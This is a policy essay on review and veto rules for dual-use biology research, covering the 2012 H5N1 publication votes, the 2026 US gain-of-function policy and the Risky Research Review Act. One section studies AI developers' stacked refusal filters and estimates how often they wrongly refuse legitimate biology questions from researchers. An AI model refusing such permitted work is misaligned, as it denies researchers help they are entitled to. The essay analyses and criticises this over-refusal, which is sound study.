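The World Health Organization (WHO) invited 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012, including the two lead researchers and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read both papers in full and in redacted form. According to the meeting's report, they reached a consensus that redaction would not work for these papers. Nobody had a way to send the missing details to the right people around the world and keep them confidential, and some participants thought a knowledgeable scientist could work them out.

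The participants preferred full disclosure on public-health grounds, but they first wanted a plan for explaining the studies to the public and a review of laboratory safety. Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH institute that had funded the research, said in a press interview quoted by the blog emptywheel that the consensus was very strong but not unanimous. He said the United States had not joined it and that he still agreed with the board. Most participants were academic flu researchers, so the meeting was not a neutral check on the board's judgment.

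### The March vote under different rules

Both groups revised their papers, and the board considered the new versions on 29 and 30 March at the health department's request. The members present voted unanimously to recommend full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's. The board asked Fouchier for scientific clarifications and advised him to leave out some further information that someone might misuse.

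All the usual voting rules would have given the same result for both papers in November and for Kawaoka's paper in March. Only the result for Fouchier's paper in March, when the vote was 12–6, depends on which rule is used.

| Rule for release | Approvals needed from 18 | Objections needed to block | Result with 12 approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 18 | 1 | Blocked |
| Three-quarters | 14 | 5 | Blocked, two approvals short |
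| Two-thirds | 12 | 7 | Released, with no approvals to spare |
| Majority | 10 | 9 | Released, with two approvals to spare |

One changed vote would have blocked the paper under a two-thirds rule, and three would have blocked it under a majority rule. Keim told *Nature* that even the 12 who voted for publication were uneasy, because they were unsure how dangerous the virus was. One of them might easily have voted against it.

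Absences could have affected the outcome if the rule had counted all members, not only those voting. If the board still had 22 voting members in March, four of them did not vote. The paper's 12 votes would have been exactly enough for a majority of all 22, but it would have failed under a two-thirds rule, which would have required 15.

If an institution had picked a panel of five at random from these 18 people, a veto rule would have blocked the paper 91% of the time and a majority rule 18% of the time. All these comparisons assume that members would have voted the same way under any rule, but a member with mild doubts might have voted differently if a single objection could block the paper.

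The threshold formula gives some idea of how strongly a 12–6 vote supports release. Suppose that each member independently objects to 80% of hazardous findings and 20% of safe ones, and that half of the papers that reach the board are hazardous, because someone has already picked them out as worrying. After a 12–6 vote for release, a paper is 4,096 times as likely to be safe as hazardous. The board should block it only if a wrongful release would do more than 4,096 times as much harm as a wrongful suppression. With the invented figures in the earlier estimate of the harm ratio, the ratio would reach that level if a hazardous release had about a 0.8% chance of leading to a pandemic that kills 10 million people.

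The figure of 4,096 depends heavily on the members having voted independently, but they had attended the same presentations and spent two days together. If their 18 votes carried only as much information as six independent votes, split four to two, a harm ratio above 16 would have justified blocking the paper.

### What changed between the two decisions

Yong (2012) reported in *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance* that the revised manuscripts contained no new data but cleared up some ambiguities. The new text made clear that ferrets did not die when they caught the virus through the air, though many people had believed that the airborne virus was as deadly to them as the natural one. Fouchier said the information about ferret deaths had been in the original but was less explicit. The clarification seems to have mattered a great deal, because Keim suspected that the board would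 have voted against the original versions even with the other evidence it heard in March.

Some of that evidence was new. The members saw unpublished findings about how the virus was evolving in nature. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) says they strengthened the case that the papers could improve surveillance. The members also heard a classified security briefing. CIDRAP News' *Senate committee seeks answers in H5N1 study debate* (2012) reports that Keim later told senators the briefing gave many members the impression that full publication would not increase the risk. Outsiders could not check the unpublished findings or the briefing at the time.

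The board also lost the option of selective sharing, which it had chosen in November. NIH director Francis Collins told members that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws would make it impossible to set up such sharing quickly. Kenneth Berns, a member of the board, told Holtcamp that no agency was willing to take on the job. In effect, the members had to choose between publishing Fouchier's paper in full and not publishing it at all.

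A member could therefore have changed their vote without changing their mind about the danger. Suppose a member valued full publication at +1, partial release at +3 and complete suppression at 0. That member would have voted for partial release in November and for full publication in March. Some members probably reasoned this way. Keim and several others connected with the board told *Nature* that they would still have preferred to publish the papers and control access to some of the data.

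Members also seem to have weighed the risks differently. In January, they wrote that they had balanced the risks of full publication against the benefits and found that the harm would be greater. In March, the board began from a strong presumption in favour of open communication, which put more of the burden of proof on those who wanted to withhold the paper. It would make an exception if someone could directly misuse the information to cause a significant, near-term risk, or if the risks were too great for any benefit to justify.

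The board also gave more weight to the risk that some countries with H5N1 outbreaks might think the United States was keeping health information from them and become less willing to cooperate on influenza. On 29 March, the government had announced a policy that required its agencies to review risky research earlier. Keim told reporters that the policy affected his view of the papers, because he had always been most worried about what the next experiment might be.

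The 12 and the 6 disagreed about facts as well as values. The majority thought the revised Fouchier paper would not immediately enable misuse, because the virus it described did not seem to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. The minority thought the virus did seem to be both, doubted that the findings would help surveillance soon, and feared that these particular mutations might distract health officials from more important ones in nature. Neither side gave a probability, so nobody can tell how much of the split came from different estimates of the danger and how much from different harm ratios. The written reasons may also be imperfect summaries, since several members told CTV News they had not had a chance to approve the report's final wording.

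### Osterholm's dissent and the official reply

Osterholm voted to publish Kawaoka's paper but not Fouchier's. On 12 April, he sent the NIH a six-page letter about how it had arranged the meeting, and the letter soon leaked. He believed the agenda and the choice of speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", although he said he was not suggesting a sinister motive. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) summarised his complaints. Osterholm directed the centre that publishes CIDRAP News, but the news staff also reported the NIH's reply at length.

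Osterholm complained about the experts who discussed whether people without much skill or money could repeat the experiments. They did the same kind of research as Fouchier and Kawaoka, he wrote, so the board's decision would affect their work. He also wanted to hear from people who tracked H5N1 in the field, because some of them had told him that the data would not change their work much without major new resources. He called the security briefing useless, partly because it did not cover irresponsible scientists who might repeat the work in unsafe laboratories.

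Osterholm's most quoted criticism was that the board had "kicked the can down the road to the next manuscript". Fouchier had told the meeting about a further result that was not in his paper, and Osterholm expected it to raise the same questions. He argued that by approving the current paper, the board had avoided deciding how to handle this kind of research.

Amy Patterson, the NIH's associate director for science policy, answered on 25 April. CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) reported that she denied designing the agenda to produce a particular outcome. She had sent members a draft on 21 March and found no comments from Osterholm, and the NIH had received no suggestions from him about other experts to invite. She wrote that officials from the US Department of Agriculture and the WHO had represented those who monitor the virus, and that many members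 had found the security briefing thorough and helpful. In her view, the board's task was to assess two revised manuscripts, and Osterholm had confused this with the larger policy question, which needed international discussion.

Patterson had a good answer to the charge that the NIH had ignored Osterholm's objections before the meeting. She was less convincing about the lack of disinterested technical advice. She pointed out that the board's members were experts the government had chosen for their impartiality, but those members still relied on the speakers for some of the evidence. The meeting was closed and the briefing classified, so outsiders could not judge whether the presentations were balanced.

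Two other dissenters shared some of Osterholm's concerns. David Relman said the process felt unbalanced and that he had not had enough time to assess new data that had not yet been peer reviewed. Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge, called in *H5N1* for an independent commission to replace the board, and thought that an agency that had paid for research had an inherent conflict of interest in discussions about whether to publish it. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who favoured publishing both papers, admitted to *Nature* that he had thought about the risk of voting against the agency that funded scientists like him, but said he had followed his conscience. Fauci said the idea that his institute might take revenge on board members was preposterous.

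These complaints would matter more under a two-thirds rule than under a majority rule. If an unbalanced agenda had changed one member's vote, it would have decided the result under a two-thirds rule, but it would have had to change at least three votes to do so under a majority rule.

### The Dutch export licence

On 20 April, Collins announced that he and the US health secretary accepted the board's recommendations. *Science* still could not publish Fouchier's paper, because the Dutch government insisted he needed an export licence to send the details outside the European Union. Dutch officials saw a licence as the only instrument available to them, according to a presentation from UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office.

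Fouchier first planned to submit the paper without a licence but later applied for one under protest. Had he submitted without one, he might have faced up to six years in prison, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). CIDRAP News' *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012) reported that the Dutch minister for agriculture and foreign trade granted the licence on 27 April.

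This was serial review, and the Dutch review had more legal force than the American board's. A Dutch refusal could have stopped the paper even if the board had voted 18 to 0 for publication. But the board's votes in favor had removed one obstacle, and the two governments had exchanged views before deciding, so their judgments were not independent.

Erasmus Medical Center went to court over whether scientific publications should need export licences. A district court sided with the government in 2013, but an appeal court annulled that ruling in 2015, finding that the lower court should not have taken the case because Fouchier had applied for and received a licence. The case therefore did not settle whether a government may require a licence for publishing this kind of research.

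### After publication

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. That month, emptywheel (2012) declared that the board's fears had been "entirely unfounded", but a few weeks without an attack could not show that they were.

Nobody has publicly linked an attack or an outbreak to either paper, but that is the most likely result even if the six dissenters were right about the risk. Even many years without misuse would therefore be weak evidence that the risk was low. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that publication carried a 1% or a 10% chance of serious misuse. If no misuse follows, the probability they give to the higher figure should fall only from 50% to 48%. A later attack would not prove the dissenters right unless investigators could show that the attackers had needed the paper.

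The benefits are also hard to trace. The majority expected the findings to help officials recognise dangerous strains, assess their risk and decide which vaccines to stockpile. If a health agency later spotted a worrying strain, supporters of publication would have to show that the agency would have missed it without the papers. Partial release might have provided some of the benefit, since governments could learn from the general conclusion alone that H5N1 could adapt to mammals. If surveillance improved little, the cause might be the shortage of money and staff that Osterholm had described.

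It is also unclear how much protection a veto would have provided. Butler and Ledford report in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who opposed the research, said much of the information was already public and the rest would probably have leaked. If he was right, blocking Fouchier's paper would mostly have delayed the spread of the information. The months of review also had a downside, but Fouchier himself said scientists had needed the time to investigate the issue and explain it to the public.

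The effects on policy are easier to see. In March, the board urged the government to develop a secure way to share sensitive findings with people who needed them. According to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, under an American directive from 1985, basic research could only be published openly or classified. Editors almost always published later papers of this kind in full, usually after asking the authors for more detail on safety and security. The botulinum papers of 2013 were an exception.

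Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, observed that the debate had largely shifted from deliberate misuse to laboratory accidents. A panel that votes on publication can do little about accidents in the original laboratory, because the researchers have already made the virus by then.

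## Who can block under present rules

The American policy of July 2026 controls federal money for experiments, so most of the people who can block a project see it before it has produced any findings. The H5N1 board voted on finished papers, but the policy doesn't assign that task to any government panel.

United States Government policy divides the riskiest laboratory work into two classes. Agencies may not fund "dangerous gain-of-function research", which is work with a biological agent that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, and that could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful, easier to spread or harder to treat. Work that could potentially lead to one of them is "potential" gain-of-function research, and an agency may fund it only after an independent body has reviewed it. The policy counts information hazards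 among the possible harms to society, so the danger of what others might learn from a project can help bring it under the rules.

The definition is also meant to exclude remote risks. A project has the potential for one of the seven outcomes only if experts in the field would generally expect a "non-trivial likelihood" of it. Outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely do not count, so one expert who can imagine a disaster should not be enough to bring a project under review. This standard is narrower than the NIH's approach in 2025, when its leadership wanted a list of every project that could potentially meet the definition then in use. How much the wording helps depends on who applies it, starting with the applicant.

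### From the scientist to the funding agency

The scientist who leads a project attests in writing whether it falls into either gain-of-function class. If it might, the scientist and the institution's review entity write a first analysis of the risks and benefits before the application is submitted. They write a full assessment, with a plan for reducing the risk, only if an agency is considering the project for funding.

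A separate official at the institution then has to certify that the application is accurate and truthful. The policy calls this person the institutional contact for dangerous gain-of-function research. If an institution does potentially dangerous work, all its applications for federal money need this certification, even those for harmless projects. The policy does not say what happens if the official refuses, but the application would then fail to meet the requirement, so in practice this one person can stop it.

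| Who | Formal role | Power to stop the work |
|---|---|---|
| Lead scientist | Attests whether the rules cover the project | Can drop or redesign it, and must halt it if it turns out to be dangerous |
| Institutional review entity | Assesses risks and benefits with the scientist | No stated power to refuse, but potentially dangerous work needs its assessment |
| Certifying official | Certifies the application | Can apparently stop it by not signing |
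| Independent review body | Recommends for or against funding | No formal power to refuse, but the agency must wait for its recommendation |
| Funding agency | Decides | Can refuse any project |

Only the agency formally decides whether to fund a project. The independent body makes a "final recommendation", and the policy does not specify whether an agency may fund a project that the body has advised against. The agency might be free to do so, as with any other advice, but an adverse recommendation will probably block funding in practice. The body's task is to make sure that a project is not dangerous gain-of-function research, which no agency may fund. To overrule the body, an agency would have to argue that the body had misread the definition of such research, and few officials are likely to take that risk.

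A favourable recommendation carries less weight than an unfavourable one, because the agency can still reject the project. A potentially dangerous project must pass every stage, and no later stage can reverse an earlier rejection. The process is therefore a serial review, in which errors accumulate as described earlier.

The agency must also check the attestations for all proposals it is considering, and it can bring a project into review by identifying it as potentially dangerous, even if the scientist and the institution both said it was not. No provision lets the agency excuse a project from review when an applicant has reported it unnecessarily.

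### The missing voting rule

The policy contains no voting rule for the institutional entities or for the independent body. An institution would comply whether it required all five members of its entity to agree on an assessment or let a majority decide. The independent body will write its own charter, procedures and criteria, which may include a voting rule.

The choice of voting rule could greatly affect how many safe projects the body turns down. The policy lists 13 fields that the body must cover, from microbiology to cybersecurity and ethics. Suppose it had one member for each field, and each member independently objected to 20% of safe projects. If a favourable recommendation had to be unanimous, the body would turn down 94.5% of safe projects. If it needed only a simple majority, the body would turn down 0.7%. In practice, one member might cover several fields, and members who discuss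 a project do not judge it independently. Even so, a veto rule would suit such a varied body poorly unless most members rarely objected outside their own field.

The body can ask for more information, and the risk-reduction plan lets a scientist change an experiment to make it acceptable. If the body still advises against the project, the policy gives the scientist no right to an appeal, a second hearing or even a written explanation. The body must publish an annual report on its recommendations, leaving out sensitive details, and the report might show how often it advises against projects.

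### Delay and emergencies

The 90-day target for a recommendation applies only "to the extent practicable". If the body misses it, nothing happens and the agency keeps waiting, so not responding has the same effect as objecting.

The body must set up procedures for finishing a review within 30 days when the work responds directly to a declared public-health or agricultural emergency or is critical to national security. In the earlier example of a vaccine that would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, a 90-day delay would lead to about 247 deaths and a 30-day delay to about 82, if the review delays the vaccine by its full length.

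Only the head of an agency or a representative, not the scientists themselves, can request the faster route, and must do so in consultation with two senior White House officials. The potential benefits must also exceed the potential risks, which is much of what the review is supposed to establish. The route will probably work best for projects that already have powerful supporters. A laboratory that notices something worrying before anyone has declared an emergency would have to wait for the ordinary review, unless the work was critical to national security.

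### Penalties and audits

The policy penalises people who fail to report a hazard, but not those who report a harmless project. A scientist who does not recognise and report unexpected dangerous gain-of-function research may lose current federal funding and become ineligible for life-science funding for up to five years. The wording covers honest mistakes as well as lies. An institution that breaks the oversight and reporting rules faces the same maximum penalty. The policy also makes compliance "material" to federal payments under the False Claims Act, the main American law against defrauding the government.

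To see how this could affect behaviour, suppose reporting a project delays one grant by three months, a violation costs five years (60 months) of funding, and the government discovers a quarter of all violations. A scientist who cared only about funding would report the project if the chance that the rules covered it was above 3/(60 × 0.25), or 20%.

The certifying official has more to lose, because a violation could bar the whole institution. At a university with 500 federal life-science grants, the same reasoning gives a cut-off of 3/(500 × 60 × 0.25), or 0.04%, so the official should want a project reported even if there is only a 1 in 2,500 chance that the rules cover it.

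These numbers are invented, and the government may rarely impose the maximum. If it did so for only one in a hundred discovered violations, the official's cut-off would rise to 4%, and a scientist with purely financial motives would never report anything. The two people who sign the application may therefore have opposite biases, with the scientist's stronger where enforcement is weak and the official's stronger where it is strict.

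The independent body may still clear a project that was reported unnecessarily, but the report adds work and delay. It also lowers the share of hazardous projects among those the body sees. Under the threshold formula, the body should then require more objections before it blocks a project.

Audits, like the penalties, deal with wrong claims that a project is not covered. Each year, the independent body may randomly check up to 25% of the attestations that a project is not covered, but there is no minimum, so it could comply by checking none. If it does check a random sample, the government can estimate how much risky work escapes review.

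No equivalent sample covers projects that reviewers refused, scientists halted or applicants abandoned. The White House science office and other agencies may look at a selection of studies to see whether funders apply the policy consistently. This could reveal that one agency is much stricter than the rest, but not how often all of them were too strict. The government will therefore collect evidence of excessive leniency but very little of excessive strictness, which is likely to make the system stricter over time even if everyone responds sensibly to the evidence.

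Stopping a project is also easier than restarting it. A scientist whose project might have become dangerous gain-of-function research must halt it immediately and notify three parties within 24 hours. The policy sets no deadline for any of them to decide whether the work can continue.

### When the new system starts

As of early October 2026, the review system is still being set up. The policy gives agencies 90 days, until 18 October, to create the independent body. Funding agencies have until 17 November to issue guidance that defines roles and review standards, and the President's office gives final clearance to their plans. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their review entities and appoint their certifying officials.

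The suspension of potentially dangerous projects that began in 2025 continues until agencies have issued their guidance and the review mechanisms exist. If everyone uses all the time allowed, it will last more than 20 months. A suspended project that then needed a full 90-day review could wait until the middle of April 2027, almost two years after the original order. Only a body that the government has yet to create could let these projects proceed, so each missed deadline extends the suspension without any further decision.

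A second set of rules may change the local stages. NIH's *Request for Comment* (published 19 August 2026, open for comments until 19 October) proposes a new biosafety policy to replace the agency's guidelines on genetic engineering. The new policy would cover all biohazards, strengthen the role of each institution's laboratory safety committee, and remove "red tape" for low-risk work. It is separate from the guidance that the July policy requires. A project with a dangerous pathogen might therefore need approval from both the safety committee and the new review entity, although the July policy encourages institutions to let the two share members.

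### Supporters and critics

Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the NIH, announced the policy on 28 July. *NIH Announces Policy to Prohibit Gain-of-Function Research* (Salgado, 2026) quotes him as saying that the government would for the first time have an explicit prohibition on research "which can significantly endanger American lives". He also praised the policy's independent reviews and strong enforcement.

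Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns for tighter control of virus research, was equally pleased with the policy, which Wain-Hobson called excellent in *Headwinds and harm*, an essay for the group. The two endorsements are not independent, because Biosafety Now's *Historic Biosafety Law Advances with Strong Bipartisan Support!* listed Bhattacharya as a board member in 2024, when a Senate committee approved an earlier bill on the subject. He argued then that scientists should no longer have "carte blanche to regulate themselves", and that the people who pay for research should have a say in the risks.

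W. Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff had argued in a newspaper commentary that the country needs gain-of-function research to fight future pandemics. Wain-Hobson replied that they had confused ordinary studies of gene function with dangerous ones, and challenged them to name one diagnostic test, drug or vaccine that the dangerous studies had helped to develop. The challenge is fair, since a panel cannot weigh a benefit that nobody can describe. But he also assumes that reviewers can reliably tell the two kinds of study apart before an experiment begins. If they cannot, a ban on dangerous studies will also stop some ordinary ones.

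Wain-Hobson said it would be "a dereliction of duty" to neglect research on natural viruses. His example was an outbreak of Andes hantavirus on a cruise ship. Scientists were able to reassure the public because earlier work had shown that the virus could pass between people, though with difficulty. Much of the tuberculosis research suspended in 2025 also concerned a pathogen as it exists in nature, according to the activists who defended it. By Wain-Hobson's standard, a policy that kept stopping such work would be failing, even if it controlled engineered viruses well.

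Lipkin and Fischhoff's argument is strongest for research near the edge of the definition, where reviewers are most likely to stop a useful project by mistake. It is weaker for the few experiments that almost any reviewer would refuse.

Others think the policy leaves too much power with funders. In an August *New York Times* essay, the molecular biologist Alina Chan called for an independent regulator. The Defender's *New York Times Publishes Op-Ed Calling for Stronger Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research* reported her view that the country lacks a binding standard, and that neither the scientists who do the research nor their funders should write or enforce one. The July policy falls short of this because the funding agencies create the independent body and make the final decision. The policy also has little power over privately funded research, and according to one of its own footnotes,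 stopping all dangerous work would require new legislation.

### The Risky Research Review Act

The bill now before the US Congress would move the decision from the funders to a nine-member Life Sciences Research Security Board. The board would have 120 days to decide "by a majority vote" whether an agency may fund a high-risk project, and its decision would bind the agency. The board would also vote on the minimum safety and security measures, so it could approve a project with conditions.

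The bill lists 11 matters for the board to consider, including threats to public health and national security, the risks of the information produced, the expected benefits, and whether a safer method would bring the same benefits. None of them can be decisive alone. A member who thinks a project threatens national security can vote against it for that reason, but the board cannot treat the threat as an automatic bar.

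Section 7906 does not specify whether the majority is of all nine members or only of those who vote. For projects that agencies were already funding when the bill became law, it requires "a majority vote of members of the Board", which suggests that the difference might matter. If approval always takes five votes and one member withdraws because of a conflict of interest, four objections are enough to block a project. If each reviewer objects to 80% of hazardous projects and 20% of safe ones, the withdrawal would raise the share of safe projects blocked from 2.0% to 5.6%. If approval takes only a majority of those voting, a four-to-four tie also blocks the project, because an agency may not fund high-risk work without the board's approval.

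Under the bill, the board could start a review more easily than it could finish one. Agencies would have to tell the board about every life-science award 30 days in advance. The board could then call in any award for review, and the agency could not pay until the board had decided. The bill does not require a majority vote to call in a project or to temporarily suspend work already under way. The board could set voting rules for these steps in its own regulations, but as the bill stands, a delay might begin without the support of most members.

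An agency that disagrees with a decision has ten days to ask for a meeting. The bill does not require the board to reconsider, and it gives the scientist no role. It bars agency staff from influencing decisions about research that their agency funds. This protects the board from pressure but may keep out people who know the project well. However, each agency must provide at least one employee to give technical help.

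The bill makes an exception for emergencies. If an agency asks for a quick decision on research related to a public-health emergency or a specific national security concern, and the board does not answer within 15 days, the agency may fund the work temporarily. Under the July policy, the agency would have to keep waiting for an answer.

| | Policy of July 2026 | Risky Research Review Act |
|---|---|---|
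| Final decision | Funding agency | Board |
| Voting rule | None stated | Majority |
| Time for an ordinary review | 90 days where practicable | 120 days |
| If reviewers are silent in an emergency | The work waits | Temporary funding after 15 days |
| Appeal | None stated | None, but the agency may ask for a meeting |
| Failures to report that bring penalties | Some honest mistakes as well as false statements | Knowing failures |
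| Audit | Up to 25% of attestations that work is not covered | Periodic audit of the board |

The bill defines penalties more carefully. Applicants would make their statements under penalty of perjury, but would face exclusion from federal funding only if they knowingly gave a false statement or knowingly failed to report a change promptly. Officials who knowingly failed to check applicants' statements could face discipline and would permanently lose their security clearances. As in the July policy, officials would face no penalty for sending too many harmless projects to the board.

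Refusals would be easier to see than under the policy. Whenever the board blocked an award, it would have to notify two congressional committees. Its annual report would describe each decision and include the views of any member who wanted them recorded, so a dissenting minority could explain itself as the H5N1 dissenters did. The drafting is flawed, however, because the deadline for the first report runs from the date the board sets up a panel of outside experts, which it does not have to do. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would also audit the board periodically. These audits could examine wrongly blocked projects, but the bill does not require this.

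The bill is not law. The U.S. Senate version came out of committee without amendment on 17 September 2025 and went onto the calendar of bills that the full Senate may consider. In June 2026, CongressDocket, an unofficial tracker, showed no later action, and the House counterpart, H.R. 1864, was still in committee. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in January 2027.

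That happened to the previous bill, which a US Senate committee approved by eight votes to one in September 2024, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges' *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research Review Act*. The board it proposed would have had the same mix of members and the same binding power, according to *Senate Report 118-264*. Richard Ebright, who had opposed the H5N1 research, supported the bill and said its definitions covered less than 0.1% of biomedical research. If he was right, a board that was too strict would affect few projects, though possibly some important ones.

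### What journals can stop

Neither the policy nor the bill requires journals to screen papers. The United States Government says only that publishers "should consider" review procedures for potentially dangerous research, and that editors "could consider" a stricter review than usual. If a journal asks, authors must describe their precautions and say whether the institution's entity has reviewed the work.

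Two other provisions affect publication more directly. An agency can make a grant conditional on limits to sharing information, so it may restrict a future paper before the first experiment. Research institutions must also avoid publicly releasing information that compromises national security or the safety and security of research. The policy does not specify who at the institution decides this, by what vote or within what time, so a university could leave the decision to a panel or a single lawyer.

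Journals have historically blocked very few hazardous findings. In figures Rappert collected for 2005 to 2008, Nature's publisher flagged about one in 2,600 biology submissions and rejected none of the flagged papers on security grounds. The figures do not show how a journal would treat a flagged paper in 2026, and they leave out papers that authors never submitted because they expected trouble.

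Editors were much more likely to ask for changes than to refuse a paper for security reasons. The low rejection rate suggests that journals were not a major source of wrongful suppression in those years. It does not mean that the screening was too lenient, because there may have been few hazardous papers to find.

A journal's refusal is also weaker than an agency's, because the authors can send the paper elsewhere or post it online. Suppose each journal independently blocks 80% of hazardous papers and 20% of safe ones, and determined authors try three journals. At least one journal would then accept about 49% of the hazardous papers and more than 99% of the safe ones. Funding requires every stage to agree, but publication requires only one willing journal, which is the condition behind the original unilateralist's curse. A country that is strict about funding and relaxed about publication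 may therefore prevent many safe experiments from starting and still do little to contain a hazardous result that a permitted experiment unexpectedly produces.

### AI developers

A company that trains an AI model with its own money falls largely outside these rules. The July policy does not cover most purely computational biology. The Risky Research Review Act might cover more of it, since its definition of life-science research includes bioinformatics, but it too covers only federally funded work. Neither text specifies who inside a company must approve the release of a model or of a hazardous finding.

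A developer can block hazardous information when its model answers a question or when it decides whether to release the model. To block answers, it can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, screen each question with one automatic filter and screen each answer with another. If any of the three can stop an answer, they form a panel with a veto rule. For example, if each wrongly stops 1% of legitimate biology questions and their errors are independent, together they stop about 3%. A researcher who asks 50 such questions during a project then has a 78% chance of at least one wrongful refusal.

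The filters' errors would probably overlap, since filters tend to react to the same alarming words. This overlap would lower the total number of refusals but concentrate them on certain people. A virologist working on a vaccine might be refused every day, while a historian of medicine might never notice the filters. The average refusal rate across all users would hide this, just as the harms of suppression are easy to miss elsewhere.

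A veto is nevertheless easier to defend here than on a review panel. One refused answer usually does little harm, because the user can rephrase the question or look the answer up. Suppose one biology question in 100,000 comes from someone who wants to cause harm, and the filters together catch 95% of those questions and wrongly stop 3% of the others. The filters would refuse about 3,200 legitimate questions for every malicious one they stopped. This is worthwhile if letting one malicious question through does more than 3,200 times as much harm as refusing a legitimate one. That could easily be true of a question about a dangerous pathogen, but not of most questions about cell biology.

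A developer can reduce the damage by giving vetted researchers access with fewer filters. If vetting made malicious questions 100 times rarer, the same filters would be worth keeping for that group only if the harm ratio reached about 320,000. But whoever approves the applicants becomes another person who can block. A researcher who is wrongly rejected loses much more than one answer, and people without a well-known employer may find it harder to prove that they are trustworthy.

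Who can block a model's release depends on how the company divides authority. If a safety team advises and the chief executive decides, the team cannot block a release, and the decision depends on one person's judgment. If the safety, security and legal teams must each sign, any of them can block it. In the noisy-estimate model, a single decision-maker wrongly blocks a release worth +1 about 16% of the time and wrongly approves a release worth −1 equally often. Requiring three signatures raises the rate of wrong blocks to 40% and cuts the rate of wrong approvals to 0.4%.

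Competition between companies affects whether it is better to let one executive decide on a release or to require three signatures. If five developers have equally dangerous models, each worth −1, and a single executive decides at each company, there is a 58% chance that at least one model will be released. If each company requires three signatures, the chance is 2%. The calculation assumes that the companies judge independently. If executives release a model because they expect a rival to do so, the chance with single executives is higher than 58%, and teams under the same commercial pressure may sign when they should not.

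## Alternatives to a single yes-or-no vote

Requiring three signatures instead of one to release a finding reduces wrongful releases but causes more wrongful suppressions. Any change to the blocking threshold has the same trade-off, as long as reviewers vote once on the same evidence. To reduce one error without a matching rise in the other, an institution must gather better evidence, make more use of what its reviewers know, or allow outcomes other than full release and permanent secrecy.

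### One objection opens a fuller review

In two-stage review, a few people read every finding, and any one of them can send it to a larger panel. Only a vote of that panel can block the finding. Under majority rule with a separate veto, one member can still block a finding alone.

Suppose one finding in ten is hazardous and all reviewers judge independently. Three first readers each object to 80% of hazardous findings and 20% of safe ones. If any of them objects, nine other reviewers examine the finding, question the authors and consult specialists. With this extra evidence, each of the nine objects to 90% of hazardous findings and 10% of safe ones, and five objections block release.

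The first readers unanimously approve 51.2% of safe findings and 0.8% of hazardous ones, and all of these go straight to publication. The larger panel reviews the rest and misjudges about 0.09% of each kind.

| Rule | Safe findings wrongly blocked | Hazardous findings wrongly released | Findings the larger panel examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any first reader can veto | 49% | 0.8% | None |
| Majority of the first readers | 10.4% | 10.4% | None |
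| Two-stage review | 0.04% | 0.9% | 54% |
| Larger panel decides every case by majority | 0.09% | 0.09% | All |

Two-stage review keeps nearly all of the veto's protection and blocks about one safe finding in 2,300, compared with one in two under the veto. The three-reader veto would do less harm than two-stage review only if the harm ratio were above about 5,000.

Most of the gain comes from the better evidence at the second stage. If the nine reviewers were no more accurate than the first readers, two-stage review would block 1.0% of safe findings and release 2.7% of hazardous ones. The first stage saves work but does not improve protection, as the last row of the table shows. It spares the larger panel almost half its cases, but 0.8% of hazardous findings are released without that panel examining them.

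First readers may object more freely when an objection leads only to a second look. If each objected to 95% of hazardous findings and 50% of safe ones, the larger panel would have to examine 89% of all findings, but only about 0.1% of hazardous findings would be cleared and about 0.1% of safe ones blocked. Under an ordinary veto, the same objection rates would block 87.5% of safe findings.

Breast-screening programmes have used this design for years, and researchers can count its errors because missed cancers are usually found later. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad et al., 2022) covered 487,118 women in Norway. Two radiologists independently scored each woman's images. If either saw anything suspicious, they discussed the case and decided whether to recall her for tests, consulting a third radiologist if they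 could not agree.

The radiologists recalled 19,780 women and dismissed another 30,242 after discussion. Recalling every woman whose images either radiologist found suspicious would have meant two and a half times as many recalls. But requiring both radiologists to be suspicious from the start could have missed 697 of the 3,024 cancers found by screening. Of the dismissed women, 117, or about one in 258, were diagnosed with cancer before their next screening was due. Some of those tumours may have developed after the images were taken. Still, dismissed women had 2.4 times the odds of such a cancer as women whose images neither radiologist had found suspicious, so a rejected objection can still be informative.

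A second stage of review can wrongly dismiss warnings from the first. In a Dutch study of 106,093 screenings (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009, *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*), the radiographers who take the images also read them, and flagged 713 cases that the radiologists had passed. Two radiologists, told what the radiographers had noticed, looked again and referred 122 of these women, 36 of whom had cancer. Referring all 713 would have caught 28 more cancers, so the two radiologists overruled 28 of 64 correct warnings. A review panel could make the same mistake with a first reader whose expertise it does not share, so that reader should be able to present the case to the panel in person.

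### Blocks that expire

A block can also lapse after a fixed period unless the panel renews it and gives its reasons. Expiry shortens wrongful suppressions but does not reduce how many are imposed. In the botulinum case, the journal could have used a yearly renewal to ask for an independent test of the existing antitoxins.

Coordinated disclosure in software security offers a model. Researchers who warn a vendor about a flaw also set a date for publishing it. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for such flaws, has traditionally allowed 90 days. The vendor can delay publication until the deadline, but can't keep the flaw secret indefinitely by saying that the fix is not ready.

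The comparison with software flaws fails where no fix is possible. Unlike most software flaws, a new pathogen may still have no remedy after 90 days, or even ten years, and the finding is then just as dangerous when the period ends. The deadline also works by putting pressure on the company that can repair the flaw, and no single organisation can repair the world's vulnerability to a virus. For a pathogen, the end of the period should therefore lead to a new decision, not automatic publication.

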